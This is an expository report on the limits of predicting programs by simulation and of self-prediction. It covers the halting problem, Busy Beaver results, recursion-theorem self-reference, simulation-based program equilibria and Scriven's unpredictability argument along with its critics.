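# Predicting a Program by Simulating It, and the Limits of Self-Prediction

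## What running a program for a limited time can show

A computer program is a fixed list of instructions, so anyone with a copy can predict what it will do by simulation, which means running the copy and watching. Simulation works well for short programs that are unaffected by the observer. It is harder when the program takes longer than the observer can wait or when its behaviour depends on the prediction. Since the 1930s, researchers in computability theory, the study of which problems a mechanical procedure can solve, have examined how much can be learned from a finite run. Game theorists, decision theorists and philosophers have studied programs and people that simulate their own predictor, react to its forecast, or try to forecast themselves. The predictor may be a person, another program or a physical device.

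### Programs, steps and configurations

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person calculating on paper to a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. The program is a finite table of rules that determines what the machine writes on that square, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Each application of a rule is one step. The symbols on the tape at the start are the input. In the usual modern version, the machine halts when no rule applies, and the symbols then on the tape are the output.

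A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment: the contents of the tape, the position of the scanned square and the internal state. Each configuration determines the next, so a copy of a program that starts from the same input goes through exactly the same configurations as the original. This is why simulation works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that the model assumes an endless tape and unlimited time, so that no function counts as uncomputable merely because a computer ran out of storage or time.

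Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the written description of any other machine and reproduces its computation step by step. In this report, a simulation works the same way: a predictor runs a copy of a program on a chosen input to see what it does. A bounded simulation has a step budget, the largest number of steps it may use, and stops when the budget runs out, even if the program has not finished.

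### Finished and unfinished runs

Suppose a predictor runs program P on input x for at most n steps. If P halts in that time, the predictor knows P's output on x for certain. If P is still running after n steps, the predictor knows only that P does not halt on x within n steps. P might halt on the next step, a billion steps later, or never.

The early part of a run can also mislead. A program might write "cooperate" in the place reserved for its output, count to one million, replace the word with "defect" and halt. A simulation limited to 900,000 steps would show "cooperate" almost throughout, and a longer one would give the same wrong forecast unless it ran past one million steps. But a predictor who read the source code would find the number and the replacement instruction immediately.

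Reading the code helps less when a program searches for a counterexample to an open conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can go through these even numbers in order, try every pair of smaller primes for each, and halt at the first number for which no pair works. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe a Turing machine with only 25 states that does this. It halts if and only if the conjecture is false. The conjecture was still open when they wrote, so understanding what the machine does was not enough to tell whether it halts. Running it would refute the conjecture if it halted, but a run without a halt, however long, only confirms the conjecture for the numbers tested so far.

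An unfinished run can show that a program will never halt if a separate proof limits how long programs of that kind can run before halting. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is such a limit. It is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes when it starts on a blank tape. Blanchard and colleagues proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, so a predictor can stop simulating a five-state machine that is still running after that many steps, because it will never halt. However, no program computes S(n) for every n. For six states, the longest known halting run already exceeds a tower of powers of two whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, so even an exact value of S(6) would be too large to use as a step limit.

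A long run can provide evidence even when it doesn't provide proof. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, halts only if a certain sequence of whole numbers has, at some point, contained more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. A probabilistic analysis estimates the chance of this at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395. Blanchard and colleagues still treat the question as open, and caution that a bad probabilistic model can give a probability of 1 that a machine halts when it provably never does.

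### Finite memory and repeated configurations

For a program with finite memory, a long enough run always shows whether it halts. If everything that can change during the run, including the record of which instruction comes next, fits in m bits, there are at most 2^m configurations (1,048,576 for 20 bits). A program that has taken 2^m steps without halting has passed through 2^m + 1 configurations, counting the starting one, so two of them must be the same. Since each configuration determines the next, the program will repeat the steps between those two forever.

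The predictor therefore has a complete method. It runs the program, stops if the program halts, and reports a loop if a configuration repeats or the count reaches 2^m. This works only if the program receives no new input while it runs, since an outside signal could break the loop. The method can also take too long to be practical. At a million steps per second, the 20-bit case takes about one second, but a memory of one million bits, tiny for an ordinary computer, allows a number of configurations that is 301,030 digits long.

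With an unlimited tape, a repeated configuration still proves an endless loop, but a program can run forever without ever repeating one. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately along the tape. It cycles through the same four states, each time further to the right, so no complete configuration recurs. A predictor can catch this case too by looking for a pattern that repeats with a shift. Blanchard and colleagues built both tests into a program that runs a machine for a set number of steps and then outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. This method settled 175,373,810 of the 181,385,789 five-state machines they had to examine, or about 97 percent.

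A program can run for a very long time before it settles into a regular pattern. One of the remaining five-state machines enters its loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, which would take about 10^35 years to simulate at a billion steps per second. The researchers had to prove by other means that this machine never halts, and 12 more machines also required individual proofs.

### The input includes more than it seems

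A finished simulation shows the program's output only for the input the predictor used. When a program deals with other programs, some parts of its input are easy to overlook.

A program that flips a coin is still deterministic once the results of the flips are part of its input. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) both model randomness this way. For example, a program might cooperate if its first four random bits are all 0 and defect otherwise. A predictor who has the actual bits can determine the program's actual choice. If the predictor uses fresh bits instead, the simulation gives only a sample, which will be "defect" with probability 15/16, and the real run may turn out differently.

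A program's output can also depend on how many steps it has left. Suppose a program simulates another program and, if the simulation does not finish in time, outputs a default that its author chose in advance. With 1,000 steps left it may output the default, and with 10,000 it may finish the simulation and output something else. A simulation of this program can therefore get every step right and still predict the wrong output if it gives the copy fewer steps than the original will have.

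Some programs read the source code of the program they face, and one extreme example cooperates only if that code is identical to its own, character for character. To predict what such a program will do against a given opponent, the predictor must also give the simulated copy that opponent's exact source code, because even one extra space makes it a different input.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

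A predictor might hope to avoid these long runs with a general method that examines a program and determines whether it will halt. The halting problem is the task of doing this correctly for every program and every input, and no program can solve it. The proof is short. Suppose that a program H did solve it: given the text of any program p and any input x, H always finishes and outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. Then a programmer could use H to build a program D, which takes the text of a program p as its input and proceeds as follows:

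1. Run H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs "yes", loop forever.
3. If H outputs "no", halt.

Suppose D runs on its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D halts. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. A program like D, which obtains the prediction made about it and does the opposite, is called a diagonal program. In 1936 Turing proved a closely related result about whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.

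The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not make any particular program unpredictable. Many programs plainly halt or plainly loop. If a program halts, a predictor will eventually find out by running it and waiting. But no method can detect every program that halts and also correctly answer "no" for every program that runs forever.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the result from halting to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on which output a program gives on which input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. One such property is outputting "cooperate" on every input. If a test for it existed, one could take any program p and input x and write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then outputs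 "cooperate". The new program has the property exactly when p halts on x, so the test would solve the halting problem.

Cooper and colleagues' construction depends on whether an opponent's output is affected by its private random numbers, which, by this theorem, no program can decide in general. They instead check whether the opponent accesses those numbers during the run, which a simulator can observe directly. This check is stricter, since a program may read a number without using it.

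Unlike the general halting problem, whether a program halts within n steps is decidable for every n, because we can run the program for n steps and check whether it has halted. Rice's theorem does not apply because the question is about running time, which can differ between programs with the same outputs. The diagonal argument also fails. A program that simulates itself for n steps and then does the opposite of the simulated result has already run for at least n steps before it can act, so "does not halt within n steps" is the correct answer.

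### Programs that contain their own text

A program that simulates itself needs its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows that a program can obtain this code, even though storing a complete copy of itself would seem to require a further copy inside that one, and so on. For any computable procedure f that takes a program text and an input, there is a program e that, on every input x, does exactly what f does when given e's own text and x. In symbols, e(x) = f(e, x).

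The construction stores part of the program and rebuilds the whole from it. For any program text t, let S(t) be the text of the program "on input x, run t on the pair (t, x)". Producing S(t) from t takes only copying and pasting. Let q be a program that, given a pair (t, x), first produces S(t) and then carries out f on S(t) and x. Let e be S(q). When e receives x, it runs q on the pair (q, x). So q produces S(q), which is the text of e, and then carries out f on e and x.

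The simplest application of this technique is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Oesterheld notes that the technique also lets programs in a game refer to themselves even if they aren't given their own code. A program that uses it has the same text an outside predictor would have, but working out the output from that text is a separate task that can take as long as running the program.

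### The Prisoner's Dilemma and program games

Many of the later cases use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time and cannot make an enforceable agreement. In the version used throughout, each player either defects by taking 1 for itself or cooperates by giving the other player 3. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
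|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

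In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". If the programs are p1 and p2, the actions are p1(p2) and p2(p1), and the payoffs come from the table above. The rules must also cover programs that never halt. Oesterheld allows them to count as defecting, while Cooper and colleagues define payoffs only for programs that halt against each other with probability 1.

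A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only its own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, just as in the original game, but program games also have cooperative equilibria. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player receives 3. A player who switches to any other program will face defection and receive at most 1.

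This equilibrium is fragile because if two people write the program separately and their versions differ by a single character, both programs defect, even though both people wanted cooperation. Cooper and colleagues therefore study programs that run their opponents and respond to the opponents' behaviour. Such a program treats two opponents that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs.

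## A program asked to announce its own output in advance

Self-prediction means a program works out its own output before producing it. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text, so the obvious method is to run a copy of itself and report what the copy does. If the copy is complete and runs on the same input, this method never produces an answer.

### The regress of self-simulation

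Suppose a program Q, on input x, runs a complete copy of itself on x until the copy halts, then announces the copy's output as its own. The copy is the same program with the same input, so it also starts by running a copy, and so does every copy after it. None of them ever reaches the announcement. Counting steps also shows that Q never halts. If Q halted after t steps, its copy would also need t steps. Q would have to run those t steps and at least one more to make the announcement, so t would be at least t + 1, which is impossible.

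The same regress appears in arguments about simulating the physical world. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) considers a computer that simulates its own universe exactly. The simulation must include the computer and the simulation it is running, which must also include the computer, and so on without end. The problem does not arise for a simulation "from without", in which the computer's internal state is separate from the universe it simulates.

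It also doesn't arise if each copy receives a smaller input, as in ordinary recursion. For example, a program given 5 might run a copy of itself on 4, which runs a copy on 3, and so on down to 0, where the last copy answers immediately. The program then finishes after five copies.

A step limit ends the regress but does not make the prediction succeed. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) points out that simulation takes extra time, so a machine with a time limit cannot simulate its own full run within that limit. For example, if simulating each step takes 10 real steps, a program limited to 1,000 steps can simulate at most the first 100 steps of its copy. In those 100 steps, the copy can simulate at most 10 steps of the next copy.

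### The diagonal program with a step budget

A program could try to predict itself without running itself, for example by analysing its own text or using a mathematical shortcut. The diagonal argument covers all such methods because it depends only on the predictor's answer and when it arrives.

Suppose a predictor A takes the text of any program and forecasts whether that program will output 0 or 1. For a program of length n, A always answers within f(n) steps. A programmer can then write a diagonal program D that works as follows:

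1. Obtain D's own text, which has length n.
2. Run A on this text.
3. If A's answer is 0, output 1. Otherwise, output 0. Then halt.

A is wrong about D whichever answer it gives. D contains A as a subroutine, so the second instruction takes at most f(n) steps. If obtaining the text takes c(n) steps and the last instruction takes one, D halts within f(n) + c(n) + 1 steps. Suppose D is 1,000 symbols long, f(n) is n², and obtaining the text takes 5,000 steps. A can then take up to 1,000,000 steps, and D halts by step 1,005,001, so A fails on a program that runs only 5,001 steps longer than A.

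The time limit on A changes how the prediction fails. In *Uncomputability and free will*, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) describe the same kind of contrary agent without time limits and conclude that the predictor must run forever when it examines that agent. A predictor with a deadline must instead give an answer, which will be wrong.

The result changes if the predictor may take longer than the programs it predicts. Suppose A only has to report what each program outputs within T(n) steps, or "unfinished" if the program is still running at that point. D refutes A only if D finishes within T(n) steps, which is certain if f(n) + c(n) + 1 is at most T(n). If A simulates every program for T(n) steps, D does not finish in time and "unfinished" is correct, as with the question of halting within n steps. A method that is correct for all programs with a budget of T(n) must therefore sometimes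 take about T(n) steps or more.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this argument to "deciders", which answer yes-or-no questions, with silence at the deadline counting as "no". He tabulates all their decisions, with deciders along one side and questions along the other, and reverses the entries on the diagonal. He concludes that any general method for predicting decisions made within time T must sometimes take longer than T. His sketch leaves out the short time needed to prepare the predictor's input, which a careful proof would have to allow for.

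### The time hierarchy theorem and shortcuts

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the diagonal argument in 1965 to prove that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Fred Hennie and Stearns improved the result a year later. In its usual modern form, the time hierarchy theorem concerns two step limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of length n, where a machine can compute g(n) in about g(n) steps. If f(n) log f(n) divided by g(n) approaches 0 as n grows, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within a constant multiple of g(n) steps but not within any constant multiple of f(n) steps.

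The logarithm comes from the extra steps that simulation takes. The diagonal machine has a fixed number of tapes, but it must simulate machines with any number of tapes. Hennie and Stearns showed that a two-tape machine can reproduce t steps of any such machine in at most a constant multiple of t log t steps. When t is a million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20.

For example, let f(n) be n² and g(n) be n² (log n)². Then f(n) log f(n) is 2n² log n, and dividing by g(n) gives 2/log n, which approaches 0. So programs can solve more problems in time g(n) than in time f(n). If g(n) is only n² log n, the ratio stays at 2 and the theorem does not apply.

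The theorem shows that some problems are hard to speed up, but particular programs can still have shortcuts. Consider a program that starts with a total of 0, adds every whole number from 1 to n, and outputs the total. For n = 1,000,000, it performs a million additions. A predictor that reads the code can instead use the formula n(n + 1)/2. One addition, one multiplication and one halving give 500,000,500,000, and a short proof shows that the formula is correct for every n. If a program halts on a given input, there is always a fast predictor for that input, namely one that just prints the right answer, but the difficulty is finding it.

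Physics has many shortcuts like this. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of Kepler's laws, which predict the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules. Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if nobody can find its outcome without following essentially every step. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed a formal definition, under which a function is irreducible if every efficient machine that computes its nth value must essentially also compute all the earlier values. The sum from 1 to n does not meet this definition. Krumm and Müller note that it is unclear how many functions do, so anyone who claims that a particular process is irreducible needs an argument about that process, which the time hierarchy theorem does not provide.

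### Self-predictions that succeed

The diagonal program defeats its predictor because of how it reacts to the forecast. A deterministic program that outputs 0 or 1 can react in four ways:

| Reaction | Output if the forecast is 0 | Output if the forecast is 1 | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast and output 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the forecast and output 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output the forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
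| Output the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |

Only the last reaction makes a correct forecast impossible, and only if the forecast must be 0 or 1 rather than a probability.

A program that announces an output and then produces it has the third reaction. It might print "my output will be 1", store the 1, and output it an hour later. The prediction can also be informative, as when a chess program spends a billion steps choosing a move, announces it, and then makes it. The announcement comes before the output but after the computation that determined it, so the program saves no computation by predicting itself.

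The logician Kurt Gödel made a similar point about people. According to notes quoted by Calude, Campbell and colleagues in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he thought free will was compatible with knowing exactly what one will do, because "One does not deliberately do the opposite of what one wants."

A program that would contradict any forecast it received can still be predicted if the forecast never reaches it. In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) examine this condition for computers that control quantum experiments. They propose sending a single photon through a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits the photon's path in two and recombines the parts. The controller sets a phase φ on one path. In the ideal case, the photon reaches detector 0 with probability cos²(φ/2) and detector 1 with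 probability sin²(φ/2), so a phase of 0 always sends it to detector 0 and a phase of π always to detector 1.

The controller runs a predictor on a complete description of the experiment, including the controller's own program. If the predictor forecasts detector 0, the controller sets the phase to π, and if it forecasts detector 1, the controller sets the phase to 0. The forecast is wrong in both cases, and quantum randomness is not the cause.

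Wani and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee correct predictions for every such experiment unless the design prevents the experiment's description from affecting, through the predictor, a setting that influences the result of the same run. They call such designs "Gödel-safe". The controller may still record the description or use it to set up later runs. Even then, the predictor has to be accurate and fast enough.

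### Self-prediction by physical systems

Karl Popper used similar reasoning in a 1950 article on indeterminism in classical and quantum physics. Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and mechanically checkable proofs leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Lloyd credits Popper with suggesting that paradoxes of this kind can prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour. Popper assumed that the predictor is a physical machine and argued that the limit holds even if the world obeys classical, deterministic laws.

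The physicist Roger Penrose considered "strong determinism", the view that a precise mathematical scheme fixes the entire history of the universe. He argued that if the scheme were computable, a person could in principle calculate what they were about to do and then do something else. He therefore suggested that the scheme would probably have to be uncomputable. Calude and colleagues reply that the calculation may take too long.

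The proof defines a universal predictor as a computer U that can reproduce the output of any program on any computer in less time than the original took. Since U is itself a computer, this includes programs running on U. If the fastest program that produces a given output on U takes t steps, U would have to produce the same output in fewer than t steps, which is a contradiction. So no universal predictor exists.

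The proof is correct, but its definition requires a predictor to beat even the fastest possible program for every output. The proof therefore does not rule out a predictor that only matches the fastest programs, or one that beats slow programs such as the loop from 1 to n. Calude and colleagues go further than the proof when they conclude that algorithmic prediction is impossible in a deterministic, computable universe. Their argument still answers Penrose, because he needed the calculation to finish before the action, and nothing guarantees that it will.

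David Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* describes a physical computer by how its inputs and outputs correspond to possible histories of the universe. An output consists of a question and an answer. One computer can predict another if, for every yes-or-no question about the other's answer, some input to the first guarantees a correct reply. These definitions do not depend on how the computers work, so Wolpert's results hold for infinitely fast computers and for computers more powerful than any Turing machine. They hold even if the input already contains the correct answer.

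Wolpert proves in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* that no physical computer is predictable to itself. In the proof, the computer is asked whether its own answer is "no". If it answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", its answer is "no", so it should have said "yes". This corresponds to the last reaction in the table above. To be predictable to itself under Wolpert's definition, a computer must correctly answer every yes-or-no question about its own answer, and this one has no correct answer. The theorem still allows a computer to correctly announce a particular output. For example, if the question were whether its answer is "yes", either reply would be correct.

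Two separate computers cannot both predict each other either, provided that any input to one can occur together with any input to the other. Suppose the first has to give the second's answer, and the second has to give the opposite of the first's answer. If both were right, their answers would be both the same and different. Wolpert extends this to longer cycles, such as three computers that each predict the next. But he also gives examples in which one computer predicts another that cannot predict it in return. His later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states that for any device there is something it cannot infer, but that a second device may be able to infer it.

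Lloyd uses the limits on self-prediction to explain why people feel free. He argues that a person making a decision generally cannot know the result without going through a process at least as long as the decision itself, even in a deterministic world. He proposes a test of four questions, which the person or device being tested answers honestly:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
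3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers "yes" to the first three questions and "no" to the fourth is likely to believe that he has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system could pass if programmers enabled it to answer questions about its own operation. He also says that anyone who answers "yes" to all four questions is lying, which is too strong unless the fourth question is about all of one's decisions. The proofs show that a decider with these abilities cannot predict every decision it will make, but it can still predict many of them.

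### One agent predicting another

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, objects that such arguments do not rule out one agent, Alice, predicting a different agent, Bob. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob. In Aaronson's example, a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. This is true for large enough n, but n^2.0001 overtakes n² log n only when n has more than 50,000 digits. For inputs of ordinary size, the logarithmic factor better estimates how much extra computation Alice needs, which is still modest.

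Alice must keep Bob from hearing her prediction or working it out before he acts, since he could then do the opposite. She can still prove afterwards that she knew what he would do. Aaronson suggests sealing the prediction in an envelope, or sending it encrypted and revealing the key later. He thinks that if Alice could reliably predict Bob this way, Bob's view of himself would change as much as if he had known the predictions in advance. Aaronson therefore sets aside computational obstacles and asks whether physics allows Alice to gather enough information about Bob.

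Wolpert's theorems are consistent with this objection, since they allow prediction in one direction. Lloyd recalls that before each lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, he studied the menu for a long time and felt that he might choose anything, while his wife knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. She predicted his choice with far less effort than he put into making it. This is consistent with the theorem he proves, which is only that a general method must be slow for some decisions, but not with his broader statement that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must work at least as hard as the person making it.

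Krumm and Müller question whether the speed of a prediction matters for free will. They imagine a computer that scans a cook named John and his apartment in the evening, then runs a simulation inside a locked safe to find out what he will make for breakfast. Whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast, the computer uses only John's state from the evening before. They argue that his choice must be free in both cases or in neither, so the simulation's speed cannot determine whether he chose freely.

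They ask instead whether the simulation has to contain anything corresponding to John's thoughts and emotions. They conjecture that a machine able to reproduce the output of every program can usually do so only by following the original step by step, however long that takes. If they are right, John's reasons would be part of any successful prediction of him. They have not proved the conjecture, and much of their paper is an attempt to state it precisely.

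### Two recent impossibility claims

In *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (July 2026), Tom Altman claimed a new limit on predictors and used it to argue that P and NP are different. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check evidence for a "yes" answer within such a bound. Whether the two classes are the same is one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

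Altman considers a list of machines P_1, P_2, ... and gives each machine P_i a finite set of strings. If P_i outputs 1 on at least one of its strings, its "stage language" is the set of strings on which it outputs 0. Otherwise, its stage language is empty. A predictor must supply, for every i, a machine that recognises this language exactly. Altman proves that no computable predictor exists. He supposes there is one, changes each machine it supplies to output 1 on one chosen string, and uses the recursion theorem to find an i for which P_i behaves exactly like the changed machine for i. On every other string, P_i would have to output 1 if and only if it outputs 0.

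However, Altman also assumes that every P_i halts on all its strings. A predictor can then run P_i on each string and work out the stage language from the results. This may be very slow, but Altman's definition sets no time limit. But the recursion theorem needs a list that includes programs that never halt. If we apply it to this predictor, we get a machine that runs itself on its own input and waits for the result. The self-simulation regresses forever, so the machine never halts. Altman's two assumptions conflict, so his proof fails.

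Altman (2026) revised the argument of *A Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications* in August to give each machine a time limit. A machine's stage language now contains the strings on which it fails to output 1 in time. The theorem now states only that the set of strings a machine accepts differs from the set it does not accept. This is true but does not rule out a predictor, which is a different machine and may have more time.

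The argument about P and NP also fails. It concerns the problem of deciding whether a list contains any string from the stage language. Altman estimates that checking one string takes at most about q log q steps, where q is the length of the whole list. A program could therefore check every string in at most about q² log q steps, so by his own estimate the problem is in P. The sound part of the paper is its observation that a machine cannot agree with its own reversed output. Hartmanis and Stearns had already put that observation to much greater use in 1965.

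In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) asks whether an agent can work out how far ahead its own predictions will be accurate. Ganguly considers chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the error after time t is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ is the growth rate. The error therefore reaches any tolerated limit δ by time (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)). With λ equal to 1 per day, C and δ equal to 1, and ε equal to one millionth, that time is about 13.8 days. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely adds only 2.3 days.

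Ganguly claims that no consistent, computable reasoning system can determine its own maximum prediction time for arbitrary chaotic environments. To do so, the agent would have to certify its accuracy from every possible starting state, which is much more than announcing a single output. He only sketches a proof, writing that the task "relates to the halting problem" because the agent must check every future time. To complete the proof, he would need to show how to turn any program into an environment whose prediction limit reveals whether the program halts, and he does not. His formula also undermines the argument, since an agent that knows the formula's constants does not need to check any time beyond the limit.

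The agent would still have to check all possible starting states. This might be impossible in some environments, but the sketch does not show that it is. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It does not follow that the system cannot prove a particular bound on its prediction errors. Ganguly says he claims no new incompleteness results and no new bounds for chaotic systems. His paper's new claim is a link between the two, which remains unproved.

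## A chooser who recomputes the prediction made about him

A person can behave like the diagonal program by working out what a predictor expects him to do and then doing something else. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that such a person is unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows about him. Scriven started from predictions that fail because people find out about them. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a careless driver reveals that he expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care. A predictor can usually prevent this by keeping the prediction secret, but that doesn't work against Scriven's chooser, who repeats the predictor's calculation himself.

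### Scriven's proof

The predictor has a body of information about the chooser, which includes any laws or methods needed to draw conclusions from it. Scriven sets three conditions:

1. The chooser must take one of at least two options, is able to take any of them, and chooses rationally.
2. He wants the predictor to be wrong, and this matters more to him than which option he gets. If his favourite option is worth 10 to him and his least favourite 7, surprising the predictor must be worth more than 3.
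3. He knows what information the predictor has, and he can work out everything it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the information implies that the chooser will take option A, and that he really will.
2. The predictor reasons correctly from the information and predicts A.
3. The chooser repeats the reasoning and learns that the prediction is A.
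4. By the second condition, he now prefers every other option to A, so he takes one of them.
5. He does not take A, which contradicts the first step.

Scriven concludes that the information either contains something false or doesn't imply any particular choice. If it is entirely true, then it doesn't imply a choice, so the predictor has no prediction to keep secret.

The chooser could also make himself hard to predict by tossing a coin, but with two options the predictor would still be right half the time. Recomputing the prediction works better and needs no randomness. A computer could do it too, since the goal of defeating a predictor is easy to program. Scriven therefore argues that determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, does not make every choice predictable. It implies only that each choice has an exact explanation, which we may be able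 to find afterwards.

### Reversing the prediction, and asking a third party

The predictor cannot escape the problem by working out "left", expecting the chooser to do the opposite, and predicting "right". The chooser repeats the whole calculation, including the reversal, and defies the final result. Lewis and Richardson, though critics of Scriven, pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that this holds for any number of reversals.

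Scriven discusses a similar objection, that we can predict the chooser because he always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven answers that this rules out only one option, which leaves nine if there are ten. This answer fails in the simplest case, where there are two options and only one remains. He also argues that a predictor who knows about the chooser's motive cannot derive any prediction, so there is nothing to reverse. The predictor can still guess, but the chooser knows that a guess is not a rational prediction, and he may even take the option the predictor guessed.

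Another objection is that a third person could watch both the chooser and the predictor and predict everything. Scriven replies that this fails if the chooser also wants to defeat the third person and knows what that person knows, because the same proof then applies. However, a chooser with n options can be sure of defeating only n − 1 predictors at once. If the only options are left and right, and one predictor says "left" and the other says "right", one of them will be correct.

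This reply doesn't rule out a predictor who has information the chooser doesn't know about. Scriven accepts this and compares his result to Gödel's theorem. Adding axioms to a formal system can make an unprovable statement provable, but the stronger system has unprovable statements of its own. In the same way, he says, more knowledge about a person makes new predictions possible but always leaves others impossible.

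A critic might also doubt that a person can always do the opposite of a prediction. Scriven proposes an experiment in which someone announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. He says the experiment also covers secret predictions, because the chooser can work out the prediction and announce it to himself. But working out a prediction may take a great deal of computation, while hearing one takes almost none.

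### Lewis and Richardson's hidden premise

Lewis and Richardson, who call the chooser "the avoider", focus on this computation. Scriven's proof needs both the avoider and the predictor to finish computing the prediction. Scriven gives the avoider enough computing power to do this, but the predictor must have enough too, since otherwise its failure shows only that this particular predictor was too weak.

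The amount of computation the predictor and the avoider each need depends on how much the other does. To simulate the avoider, the predictor must reproduce the avoider's calculation, which is itself an attempt to reproduce the predictor's. Scriven tacitly assumes that both can be given enough computation to finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

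For example, suppose the predictor and the avoider each need 10 more steps than the other has. If the predictor has p steps and the avoider has a steps, the predictor finishes only if p is at least a + 10, and the avoider finishes only if a is at least p + 10. They can't both finish, because p would then have to be at least p + 20. The table shows what happens with different budgets.

| Predictor has | Avoider has | Predictor needs | Avoider needs | Result |
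|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 110 | Only the predictor finishes, and its prediction is correct |
| 100 | 105 | 115 | 110 | Neither finishes, and both have to guess |
| 100 | 110 | 120 | 110 | Only the avoider finishes, and it defies the predictor's guess |
| 120 | 110 | 120 | 130 | Only the predictor finishes, and its prediction is correct |

Other requirements would allow both to finish. For example, if each needed 10 steps plus half of the other's budget, 20 steps each would be enough. But then the predictor would have reasoned correctly from true information to a conclusion that the avoider makes false. Lewis and Richardson therefore think that Scriven's argument refutes the Compatibility Premise rather than proving that people are unpredictable.

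They say the premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough to finish" has two meanings. It can mean that the predictor could have enough steps to finish against any given avoider, and the avoider could have enough to finish against any given predictor, which is true in the example. It can also mean that both have enough steps in the same encounter, which never happens in the example.

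The same ambiguity affects what Scriven can claim. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider it cannot predict, but they say Scriven wants the stronger claim that a single avoider defeats every predictor. In the example, an avoider with 110 steps defeats a predictor with 100, but a predictor with 120 steps can predict that avoider, so no avoider in the example defeats every predictor. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but none is larger than all the others. Scriven's comparison with Gödel's theorem supports only the weaker claim, since it allows each increase in knowledge to make new predictions possible.

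Scriven could try to get the stronger claim by putting no limit on the avoider's calculation. The avoider would then delay its choice until it had either repeated the prediction or found that the predictor could not finish, and it would defeat every limited predictor. Lewis and Richardson reply that if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If two unlimited opponents met and one finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. So if the premise is false, neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider's limit could be as high as we like, but not that any being could calculate forever.

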